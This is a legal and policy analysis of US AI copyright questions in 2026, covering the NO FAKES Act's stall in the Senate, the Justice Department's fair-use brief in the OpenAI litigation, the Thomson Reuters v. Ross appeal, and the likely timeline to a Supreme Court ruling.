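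A judge would almost certainly treat an Onion video as satire. Trump's posts would vary, since a video of an opponent in an absurd costume is easy to recognize as mockery, but a realistic clip of an opponent confessing to something might not be. In both cases, the greater risk is that a platform would remove the video before a judge saw it. Cruz's objection has some merit, but it supports changing the removal procedure more than abandoning the right.

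Coons replied that this was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after hearings, technical advice and committee votes. That fairly describes the process, but the process has hardly improved the provisions on satire and counter-notices.

Senate leaders could still have scheduled a debate after an objection to unanimous consent, but that takes days of floor time and usually 60 votes to finish. There was also no obvious larger bill to attach the NO FAKES Act to. In June the Judiciary Committee's leaders, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, had proposed adding several measures to the annual defense bill. The technology measures that Axios named dealt with explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. They did not include the NO FAKES Act, although Durbin is one of its sponsors.

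As of early December 2026, neither chamber had passed S. 4591, which had been on the Senate calendar since June 24. If it is not law by January 3, its sponsors will have to introduce a fifth version. Blackburn may not be among them, because Duball expected her to leave Congress after running for governor of Tennessee.

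## The Justice Department's September 2026 brief for fair use

In a 20-page statement of interest filed on September 1, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice urged Judge Sidney Stein to rule for the AI developers. Stein oversees the combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. The filing came a little over five months after the White House asked Congress to leave the question of AI training to the courts. The department wrote mainly about the New York Times's claims against OpenAI, but said its legal arguments apply similarly to the book authors' and publishers' claims.

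The department could file without being a party or asking Stein's permission because section 517 lets it "attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending federal case. Private groups needed permission, which Stein granted for 56 briefs on November 6, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Insurance Journal reported in *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) that the government's brief has "advisory rather than legal weight" and appears to be its first in the AI training cases. Matthew Sag, an Emory University law professor who has written about this kind of copying since 2009, called the filing "a huge victory for OpenAI" but noted that Stein is free to ignore it.

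The department addressed only training on written works. As IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* pointed out, the department left open whether OpenAI lawfully acquired and stored those works and whether particular outputs infringe. The department also said it was not claiming that the government had authorized OpenAI's copying. Such a claim might have forced copyright owners to sue the United States instead. Even if Stein accepted the whole brief, OpenAI could still face the kind of claim over pirated books that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle.

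### The national interest in AI

The department began with policy, citing Trump's executive orders on American leadership in AI and a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. It argued that legal rules that make AI harder to develop in the United States help foreign adversaries that don't have them. It also pointed to scientific results, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry.

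The department's national security argument, like OpenAI's 2025 argument about China, has little to do with the four fair use factors. Sag would be surprised if a judge cited national security as the reason for a reading of section 107, but not if judges considered it "below the surface". *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, from the technology blog Techdirt, agrees with the department about fair use but calls the national security argument "pretty weak" and unnecessary.

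The national security argument also required the department to show that paying for text would seriously damage American AI companies, since jet engines matter to national security too and their manufacturers still pay for metal. But in a footnote, the department took no position on whether licensing was financially or logistically feasible. It said only that licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American AI companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property law.

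### Whether training can be judged apart from outputs

Much of the legal argument depends on treating training and output as separate uses. The department relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court said judges must analyze the specific use that a copyright owner claims is infringing. OpenAI copies an article to train a model, and a user may later get the model to reproduce part of it. In the department's view, the reproduction may raise its own legal questions but does not affect whether the training was fair. The department added that a "tiny sliver" of anomalous outputs could not justify an order restricting training.

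Sag agrees that these are legally distinct acts, but he finds the department "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He writes that it would be artificial to say those stories reveal nothing about the nature of the copying that made them possible. Edward Lee, a law professor whose work the department cites against market dilution, similarly told the Senate in 2025 that a model that routinely produces infringing outputs might not be a fair use "even in the training".

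The purpose of training is also hard to describe without mentioning outputs. OpenAI copies articles to build a model that people will use, not to gather statistics about them. The department explained why training was transformative by listing things the model can do, such as edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. Later it counted the songs and film scripts that people make with AI among the public benefits of training. If useful outputs count in favor of training, harmful ones should be able to count against it. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* also supports analyzing each use separately, but it argues that training is more transformative because people generate new, non-infringing works with the model.

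A developer can fairly answer that a tool should be judged by its normal use, not by what a determined user can force it to do, but that is a reason to look at ordinary outputs rather than ignore all of them. Sag takes this approach in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which he submitted to Stein in support of neither side. He would judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". The Times would then have to show that ChatGPT gives ordinary users substantial parts of its articles, and OpenAI could respond with evidence about its filters. Sag's test seems better than the department's rule, since a developer's choices during training affect how much text a model memorizes.

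### Why the department calls training transformative

The U.S. Department of Justice argued that newspapers publish articles to inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI copies them so that a model can learn patterns of "vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge" and respond to many kinds of requests. The department quoted both California judges, Alsup and Chhabria, who had found training highly transformative. It also relied on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy some computer code exactly so that programmers could use their existing skills on a new smartphone platform. The department argued that copying articles to teach a model was at least as transformative, and that OpenAI's commercial motive hardly mattered.

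In a footnote, the department said the second and third fair use factors both probably favored OpenAI. On the second, the nature of the work, it differed from both California judges, who had counted that factor in the authors' favor. On the third, it conceded that training involves copying entire works but argued that what matters is how much text reaches the public.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief supporting the owners, argues that training has no transformative purpose and that such a purpose would not settle fair use anyway. It also argues that *Warhol* undermines the fair use rulings that developers cite. That case concerned the licensing of an Andy Warhol portrait of the singer Prince to a magazine. The portrait looked different from the photograph it was based on, but the Supreme Court found that both served substantially the same purpose, illustrating a story about Prince.

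The Times could make a similar argument about news. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened at yesterday's trial may want the same thing as someone who opens a newspaper. The comparison is less persuasive when the person wants help with an email, which ChatGPT also provides. *Google v. Oracle* is also an imperfect precedent for the department, because the Supreme Court considered the code in that case unusually far from the core of copyright, and a newspaper feature is much closer. Still, both California judges' rulings support the department on this point.

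### Which losses count

The department argued that a loss counts under the fourth factor only if the copier provides a substitute for the author's protected expression. It relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the book-scanning decision by the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein. The court accepted that Google's snippets might cost authors some sales, but asked whether the snippets revealed enough of a book to be a significant substitute for it. The department reasoned that training by itself reveals nothing to the public, and that an output that is not substantially similar to an article cannot cause the kind of loss that counts.

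Suppose a chatbot explains the findings of a Times investigation in its own words, and a reader cancels a subscription as a result. On this view, the Times's lost revenue does not count as harm under copyright law, which is consistent with the rule that nobody owns facts.

But substantial similarity is a test for infringement, and the Times is complaining about training copies identical to its articles. As the Copyright Office had noted, section 107 does not limit market harm to the effect of infringing copies. The department can answer that courts have long read the market-harm factor in light of what copyright protects, but it is asking Stein to apply that reading to a new kind of competition.

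The department also did not address whether lost license fees count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count them, but the appeals court in New York counted them in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), after an oil company photocopied journal articles for its scientists without buying the licenses that publishers offered. The Copyright Alliance cites *Texaco* and argues that "robust" markets for AI training licenses already exist. Sag replies that copyright owners cannot control the market for a transformative use, and that a license bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit does not prove that a broader market exists. Lost license fees may be the owners' best argument before Stein, and OpenAI will have to answer it without the department's help.

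### Joan Didion and market dilution

The department called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". It noted that he had developed his theory of market dilution without briefing from the parties and in a case where it did not affect the result. It said his main mistake was to treat training and output as one continuous use. Training copies whole works without showing them to anyone, while the outputs that reach the public usually copy nothing protected. The department argued that combining the two let him find market harm without any infringing substitute.

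The department gave the example of the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It claimed that by Chhabria's logic, she should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published something, because her work competed with other literature.

The department's Didion example misstates Chhabria's theory. He treated competing books as evidence of harm from the copies made for training. He did not say that each competing book infringed, so any claim against Didion would have concerned the pages she typed, not everything she later published. He was also worried about the number of machine-written books, and Didion alone could not have flooded the market for fiction. The department has a stronger argument when it says that copyright leaves others free to learn from Hemingway's style.

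In another footnote, the department dismissed the Copyright Office's support for the theory as "threadbare". It said the views of Shira Perlmutter, the Register whom Trump had tried to remove, deserved no deference under *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Under that ruling, Stein does not have to defer to the department's interpretation either.

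Sag found the attack on dilution persuasive, but in his brief he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" might count as market harm in appropriate circumstances, so he would not rule out every claim based on competing works. The argument also matters outside Stein's court. According to Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, dilution is central to the two cases that book publishers had recently brought against Google and Meta.

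### Public benefits

In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court said that judges may weigh the public benefits of copying against the owner's losses. The department argued that the benefits of AI training far outweigh any competitive harm. It said AI helps people write stories and compose music, and that writers at the Times use AI to "conceptualize and edit" articles. For the claim about the Times, it cited a Futurism article about the newspaper's stern warning to freelancers over AI. The department also mentioned an independent writer with a background in physics teaching who used AI to help challenge the Times's reporting on data centers' water use.

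These are benefits of having AI models, and the Times wants developers to pay for licenses, not to stop building models. The relevant comparison is therefore between models trained with and without licenses, and the department cannot estimate the difference without taking a position on whether licensing is feasible. Models might become much worse, and the public would lose a good deal, if most text proved impossible to license. But if licensing proved affordable, the public could have most of the benefits while newspapers had more money for reporting.

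Sag thinks the department should have argued that licensing is impractical. He writes that collective organizations such as ASCAP can license millions of works, but not billions. In his view, the publicized deals cover only a tiny part of the text that the most advanced models need. News publishers told Stein that licenses already exist and cost little compared with what developers spend on AI, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). Both sides could be partly right, since a newspaper archive is easy to license because it has one main owner, while millions of small websites have no single owner who could license them all.

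### Would licensing favor the largest companies?

The U.S. Department of Justice warned that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford license fees, which would leave them with an "oligopoly". The fees would mostly benefit "legacy media outlets" with large archives. Independent writers could use AI to compete with those outlets, for example by generating an illustration that might otherwise require a photographer or a license.

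Techdirt calls the point about competition "the whole ballgame". It argues that many people want to punish the biggest AI companies by requiring licenses, but that the requirement would protect those companies from competition. The worry is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to pay for text.

Smaller AI companies are divided. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reported that Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, supported OpenAI, while a group of AI startups sided with the authors and publishers. Startups also face a barrier to entry besides licensing, because the computing power needed to train an advanced model is already very expensive. Congress could reduce the burden on startups through the collective licensing that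 the White House recommended, and license fees could depend on a developer's revenue.

The argument about legacy media works only for some of the plaintiffs. The department said its reasoning covers book authors, but an individual novelist is not a legacy media company. A photographer might also object that the department's example of a public benefit is a publication that no longer has to hire photographers. The department would reply that copyright does not protect photographers from competition, which is the same dispute over market harm.

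### What the department left out of the framework

The department quoted the March framework to show that its position was the president's. It summarized the recommendations on licensing, digital replicas and monitoring the law, but left out the White House's most cautious passages about training.

| | White House, March 2026 | Justice Department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is training lawful? | The administration "believes" so | Yes, "in and of itself" |
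| Contrary arguments | They "exist" | The court should reject "any argument" that training on copyrighted texts breaks the law |
| Role of the courts | They should resolve the question | The court should find fair use |
| Role of Congress | Take no action that would affect the courts' decision | Decide whether AI warrants rewriting copyright principles |
| Licensing | Congress should consider letting owners negotiate as a group | Required licensing would hamper innovation and subsidize old media |

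The words "in and of itself" make the claim slightly narrower than the framework's, because they separate training from the acquisition of the works and from outputs. Otherwise, the department was more certain than the White House had been. Legal briefs normally leave out concessions, but this one ends by acknowledging that fair use "hinges on the specific facts", which is hard to reconcile with asking a judge to reject every argument against training.

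The department's statement about Congress is harder to reconcile with the framework. It told Stein that rewriting copyright principles for AI was a question for "the People and their elected representatives", but in March the White House had asked Congress not to do anything that would influence the courts. The two positions are compatible if judges first apply existing law and Congress then considers whether to change it, as the White House had suggested when it recommended monitoring the litigation.

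The timing favors developers. If Stein accepts the department's argument, he will tell authors to take their complaint about dilution to Congress, which will tell them to wait until the litigation ends if it follows the White House's advice. The department added that Congress would be subject to "any applicable constitutional constraints", so the administration may believe that some protections for authors would be unconstitutional.

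### Did the brief break a promise to let the courts decide?

The administration can answer that it asked only Congress to hold back and never promised to stay silent itself. Stein can reject the brief, but he would have to follow an act of Congress.

Critics can answer that the White House deferred to the courts because it acknowledged arguments on both sides, while the department argued as if there were only one side.

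The administration did not break its word, but the actors' union and the studios, which praised it in March for leaving the question to judges, may reasonably have expected it to be more neutral. The brief also makes it harder to justify asking Congress to stay silent on the question. If a brief can inform judges without making the decision for them, so can a Senate hearing or a nonbinding resolution.

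### Publishers, commentators and federal agencies

The Times, the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis filed a 21-page response on September 28. They told Stein to give the brief "no weight at all", according to PayAuthors. They complained, among other things, that the department had filed days before the parties submitted their motions and evidence. This objection is a good one because the department made a factual claim when it called outputs that reproduce articles anomalous. It also cited a slide from OpenAI's own presentation as its source on the company's efforts to prevent such outputs.

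Their other complaints were partly right. They said the department had ignored the Copyright Office's report. The department had discussed the office's dilution theory, though only in a footnote, but had not addressed its views on pirated copies. They also said the department had departed from the White House's encouragement of licensing. This is true of its tone, but the White House had only asked Congress to consider voluntary group negotiations, and the department mentioned that recommendation.

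Axios reported that Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, called the government's argument muddled. The department presented licensing as a burden that would hold back American AI but declined to say whether licensing was feasible.

The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs filed their own motion on September 4, three days after the government's brief. They asked Stein to reject the fair use defense and to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed by pirating books, training on them and trading them "as currency". Only the claim about training conflicts directly with the department's position.

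Some critics of the administration agreed with the brief. Techdirt thought its legal analysis was correct but feared that judges would discount it because the department had damaged its credibility in other cases. The journalist Mathew Ingram agreed reluctantly in *I don't like it but the Trump DoJ is right*. But the conservative lawyer Mike Davis demanded in a Fox News op-ed that the department withdraw the filing, which he called "the art of the steal".

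Axios reported on September 19 that, according to its sources, the brief also surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. Both offices declined to comment. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, one of his senior counsel, and the head of the Civil Division signed the filing. No career antitrust attorneys did, though they sign many statements of interest. They could have tested the brief's prediction about competition in the AI market, although a copyright brief may not need an antitrust lawyer. Axios and Techdirt interpreted the filing differently, and neither account proves why the department filed it. Axios saw it as part of a pattern of attempts to influence cases involving the media, while Techdirt thought it looked more like the work of a few lawyers who understood copyright.

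### SAG-AFTRA takes the other side

SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have responded directly to the department, but on October 30 it joined the musicians' union and both branches of the Writers Guild of America in a brief supporting the Times. The unions asked Stein to reject fair use for AI training. They accused OpenAI of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people" and argued that unlicensed training harms the "countless professionals" behind the work as well as the companies that own it (Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*).

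This is consistent with the union's March statement, which left the question to the courts without endorsing the administration's answer. The unions' brief also responds to the department's claim that licensing would mostly subsidize old media companies, since the four unions represent more than 250,000 workers. But most of those workers would benefit from license fees only if their unions could get them a share, which SAG-AFTRA's new film and television contract does not guarantee.

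Other groups that had welcomed the framework also opposed the government's position in court. Fischer (2026) reported in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* that record labels and music publishers filed their own brief, and that the talent agency WME said AI companies should be able to use creative work if they license it. Bette Midler, who had sued Ford over the imitation of her voice, was among the performers who supported the Times.

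## The courts since March 2026, and where the training question stands

On September 29, 2026, four weeks after the Justice Department filed its brief supporting fair use, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether a company could train an AI system on copyrighted text without permission, and the company lost. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was about a legal search engine, so the court did not answer the question about chatbots that the White House had left to judges. The OpenAI litigation in Manhattan tests that question more directly, and both sides have asked Judge Stein to rule without a trial.

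### What Ross copied

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, publishes court opinions, which nobody owns, and headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross Intelligence was a startup whose search engine took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

To train its system, Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo asked a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", so that the system could learn which passages answer which questions. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes because that was easy. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes.

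The trial court's opinion, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, includes an example based on a Supreme Court case about originality. The Supreme Court wrote that an original work is "independently created by the author" with "at least some minimal degree of creativity". Westlaw's editors shortened this slightly in a headnote, and the memo writer turned the headnote into a question by adding "Does" at the front and changing "means" to "mean".

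Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

### Why it was not fair use

In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge, largely refused to decide the case without a jury. On February 11, 2025, he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, no American court had previously decided whether using works as AI training data was fair use. Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with Ross's questions and the underlying opinions, and found that Ross had plainly copied 2,243 of them. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that he took into account harm to the market for legal research and to a potential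 market for AI training data. He cautioned that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

The parties asked Bibas to let them appeal before the case was finished, and he sent two questions to the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves answered both in Thomson Reuters' favor and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

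The court first held that copyright protects the headnotes, because the editors had to choose which point to summarize, which facts to include and how to word the result. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court was wrong about "merger," the doctrine that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. The originality example shows why this worries critics, since there are few ways to say what the Supreme Court said. But the problem mostly affects short, factual text, and a novelist could easily show that her book is original.

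The second question was fair use. Ross argued that its purpose was new because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only to train its system. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) reported. But she found Ross's use "minimally transformative" at best because both companies used headnotes to help people find the law. Ross's lawyer had partly conceded this at oral argument in June, agreeing that "at some level" a user would see the two products as the same, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026).

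Ross also relied on the Google book-scanning case and on rulings that let software companies copy code to make compatible products. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the court distinguished these cases. Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading a book, and could lead people to buy one. The software companies needed to copy to reach the parts of the code that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, which were free, and the court wrote that, "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

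The second fair use factor slightly favored Ross, because headnotes are published and largely factual. On the third factor, Ross argued that it had taken only about 0.08 percent of the 28 million headnotes on Westlaw. The appeals court replied that this was more than Ross needed, and that each headnote is a complete work. Bibas had decided this factor in Ross's favor because Ross's users never saw the headnotes. The Justice Department argued similarly for OpenAI that what matters is how much text reaches the public, so the appeals court's different approach could be important in other cases.

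The fourth factor, market harm, favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross also argued that a loss would slow the development of AI, but this did not change the outcome.

### What could matter to chatbots

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it did not create new expression. That distinction could help either side in a chatbot case. A developer can argue that a model that writes new text is much more transformative than a search engine that returns old passages. An author can reply that a chatbot can flood the market with competing books, which Ross's system could not do.

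The ruling's treatment of outputs may be its most useful part for authors. The Justice Department had told Judge Stein that an output which copies no protected expression cannot cause the kind of market harm that weighs against fair use. Ross's outputs were passages from public court opinions and contained nothing Thomson Reuters had written, but the court still found market harm. Ross had pointed the court to the department's brief before the decision. Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

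The department could answer that Ross and Westlaw served the same purpose, while OpenAI and a newspaper mostly do not. That answer works better for some products than for others. A company might train a medical chatbot on a publisher's reference books and sell it to doctors who would otherwise have subscribed to those books. The chatbot would write its own sentences, but both products would exist to answer doctors' questions, so the case would look much like *Ross*. The comparison is much weaker if a company includes the same books in the training data for a general-purpose model, which people mostly use for email and programming. A court would then have to decide whether to judge the model by all its uses or only by those that compete with the publisher.

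The sentence about ease and necessity is also awkward for developers. Many books are out of copyright, and a novelist might argue that a developer used hers only because that was simpler than finding alternatives. The developer would reply that no free collection contains enough modern prose, and Judge Alsup accepted a version of that argument in the Anthropic case. The Third Circuit's stricter approach depended partly on its view that Ross had no transformative purpose, so a court that thinks chatbots have one might not apply that approach.

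Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training license fees as market harm. The Third Circuit wrote that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills (2026), *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). It held that such a market could exist even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed headnotes to other companies for training. Copyright owners can now cite an appeals court on this point, but the ruling is narrower than Mills suggests. The court weighed the licensing market along with Ross's similar purpose and its direct competition with Westlaw, and did not hold that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists. Mills also wrongly writes that the Third Circuit affirmed Alsup's decision, which was never before that court.

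In June, before the court ruled, Jahner (2026) described the limits of the case in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noting that headnotes are less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, draws the opposite lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Worry seems fair for companies whose chatbots replace a particular reference work or news service. For other companies, the ruling is mainly a warning that a judge may look beyond the training process to the finished product.

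The same appeals court had ruled for a defendant in April. In *ASTM v. UpCodes*, it found that a website was probably making fair use when it published copyrighted building standards that governments had adopted into law. The site had copied the standards word for word, but the court accepted that its purpose was different, because it was telling people what the law requires and not setting standards for the industry. The court also thought the standards' owner hadn't proved that the site was taking its customers. Ross relied heavily on this decision. The law firm Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* had warned that it was "not a green light for AI training", because people have a special claim to read the laws that bind them.

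### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Authors Guild and a group of writers, including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, sued OpenAI in September 2023. The New York Times followed in December. Their cases are now part of the combined litigation before Judge Stein, along with suits by other authors and news publishers. The book authors want to represent a class, but the class was still only proposed in September 2026, so a ruling against them would not necessarily bind other writers.

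A ruling that training is fair use would not end the litigation, because the authors also object to the downloading of pirated books and claim that some of ChatGPT's answers infringe. Stein refused to dismiss the claim about ChatGPT's answers in 2025. He thought a reasonable jury could find those answers substantially similar to the authors' books, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

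On September 4, 2026, the parties filed motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. They filed one set for the book cases and another for the news cases (Cader, 2026, *Authors, OpenAI File for Summary Judgement In New York Infringement Case*).

The Times argued that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles on a huge scale to build commercial substitutes for them. OpenAI answered that the law lets companies train on publicly available works and that nobody owns the facts in a news report. It cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the Times's journalism, and Microsoft made similar claims about its Copilot assistant, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*.

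OpenAI also relied on the two California rulings for Anthropic and Meta. The Times replied that the authors in those cases had not shown that the models' outputs competed with their books. This distinguishes the Meta case well but the Anthropic case less well, because Alsup thought competing books made no legal difference. The Times has a stronger argument that Stein has to follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court in New York, not the California rulings.

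The authors made a broader claim about market harm, writing that OpenAI's models "pose an existential threat to those who write and publish books", according to MLex's *OpenAI built models on 'mass piracy' posing 'existential threat'* (2026). Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) supports a motion for only partial judgment, so other issues would remain even if Stein granted the motion in full.

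All of these motions came before the *Ross* decision. The Times can now cite an appeals court that judged training by the competing product that resulted from it. OpenAI can respond that Stein doesn't have to follow a Philadelphia court and that Ross's product could not generate text.

Stein could split his ruling, for example by finding training on novels to be fair use but sending the Times's claims to trial, or by excusing the training but not the piracy. He could also decide that the evidence on substitution conflicts too much for summary judgment. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court said that a jury may have to settle disputed facts, such as whether readers use a product in place of the original, but that the judge makes the final decision on fair use. Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether all or part of the litigation should go to trial in 2027. He also has 56 outside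 briefs to consider, which he accepted in November.

### Other cases on the way

Two more California cases reached the summary judgment stage in 2026, in the same federal court where Alsup and Chhabria had disagreed. In one, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The Association of American Publishers and other groups filed a brief supporting them in March (AAP, 2026), so the training question was already before another judge when the White House published its framework.

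The other is *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in which book authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over language models. Judge Charles Breyer scheduled a hearing for October 30. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) and two allied organizations filed a brief supporting the developers, and publishers' groups asked to file their own in AAP's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026). Breyer's decision could show whether Chhabria's market dilution theory is gaining support among trial judges.

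New suits may also raise issues that fair use does not settle. Mills reported that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on October 19, alleging that it had scraped their sites in breach of their terms of service and bypassed technical protections. In at least some courts, a company can be liable for bypassing such protections even if its later use of the text would have been fair.

### How long a national answer could take

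Normally a party can appeal only after the trial court has finished with the case, which may mean waiting for a trial on damages. The appeal in *Ross* came earlier, under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), which lets a trial judge send an important and debatable legal question to the appeals court before the case ends, if the appeals court agrees to take it. *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content* (2026), by the law firm Stevens & Lee, describes the procedure.

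Even with the shortcut, the appeals court's decision came more than nineteen months after Bibas's ruling. The docket in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* shows that Ross filed its opening brief in September 2025 and that the judges heard argument in June 2026. The case against Ross, which closed in 2021, is not over. Bibas still has to deal with other issues, including whether some of the headnotes' copyrights have expired.

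If Stein rules on training in January 2027 and allows an immediate appeal, then at the pace of *Ross*, the appeals court in New York would decide around September 2028. The losing side would have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and the justices would probably consider the request in early 2029. If they accepted it too late for that term, they would hear argument in the term beginning that October and rule by about June 2030. *Warhol* took longer, almost four years from the trial judge's ruling to the Supreme Court's decision. The wait could also be longer here if Stein orders a trial first or the parties settle, as Anthropic did.

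Ross could ask the Supreme Court to step in sooner. The ordinary deadline for asking is December 28, 2026, although a rehearing request or an extension would move it. But the justices accept only a small share of cases and often wait until appeals courts disagree. They may also prefer to wait for a case about generative AI.

The appeals courts in New York and San Francisco could well disagree about whether to count lost license fees. The New York court already counted them in *Texaco*, a case about photocopied journals, while the San Francisco court might follow Alsup and Chhabria, who refused to count them. A textbook publisher that sells training licenses could then win in New York and lose in San Francisco against the same developer, over the same book and model.

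The developer could not easily confine its loss to New York. Under section 502 of the Copyright Act, a court order against infringement applies throughout the United States, and training a separate model for each region would be impractical. One unfavorable appeals court ruling could therefore affect a company's business nationwide. Copyright owners would also have a reason to choose their court carefully. They can generally sue a company where it is incorporated. For many technology companies that is Delaware, where trial judges must now follow *Ross*. A developer could ask to move the case but might not succeed.

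The Trump administration asked Congress to wait for the courts, but on this schedule the Supreme Court would rule more than a year after President Trump's term ends in January 2029.
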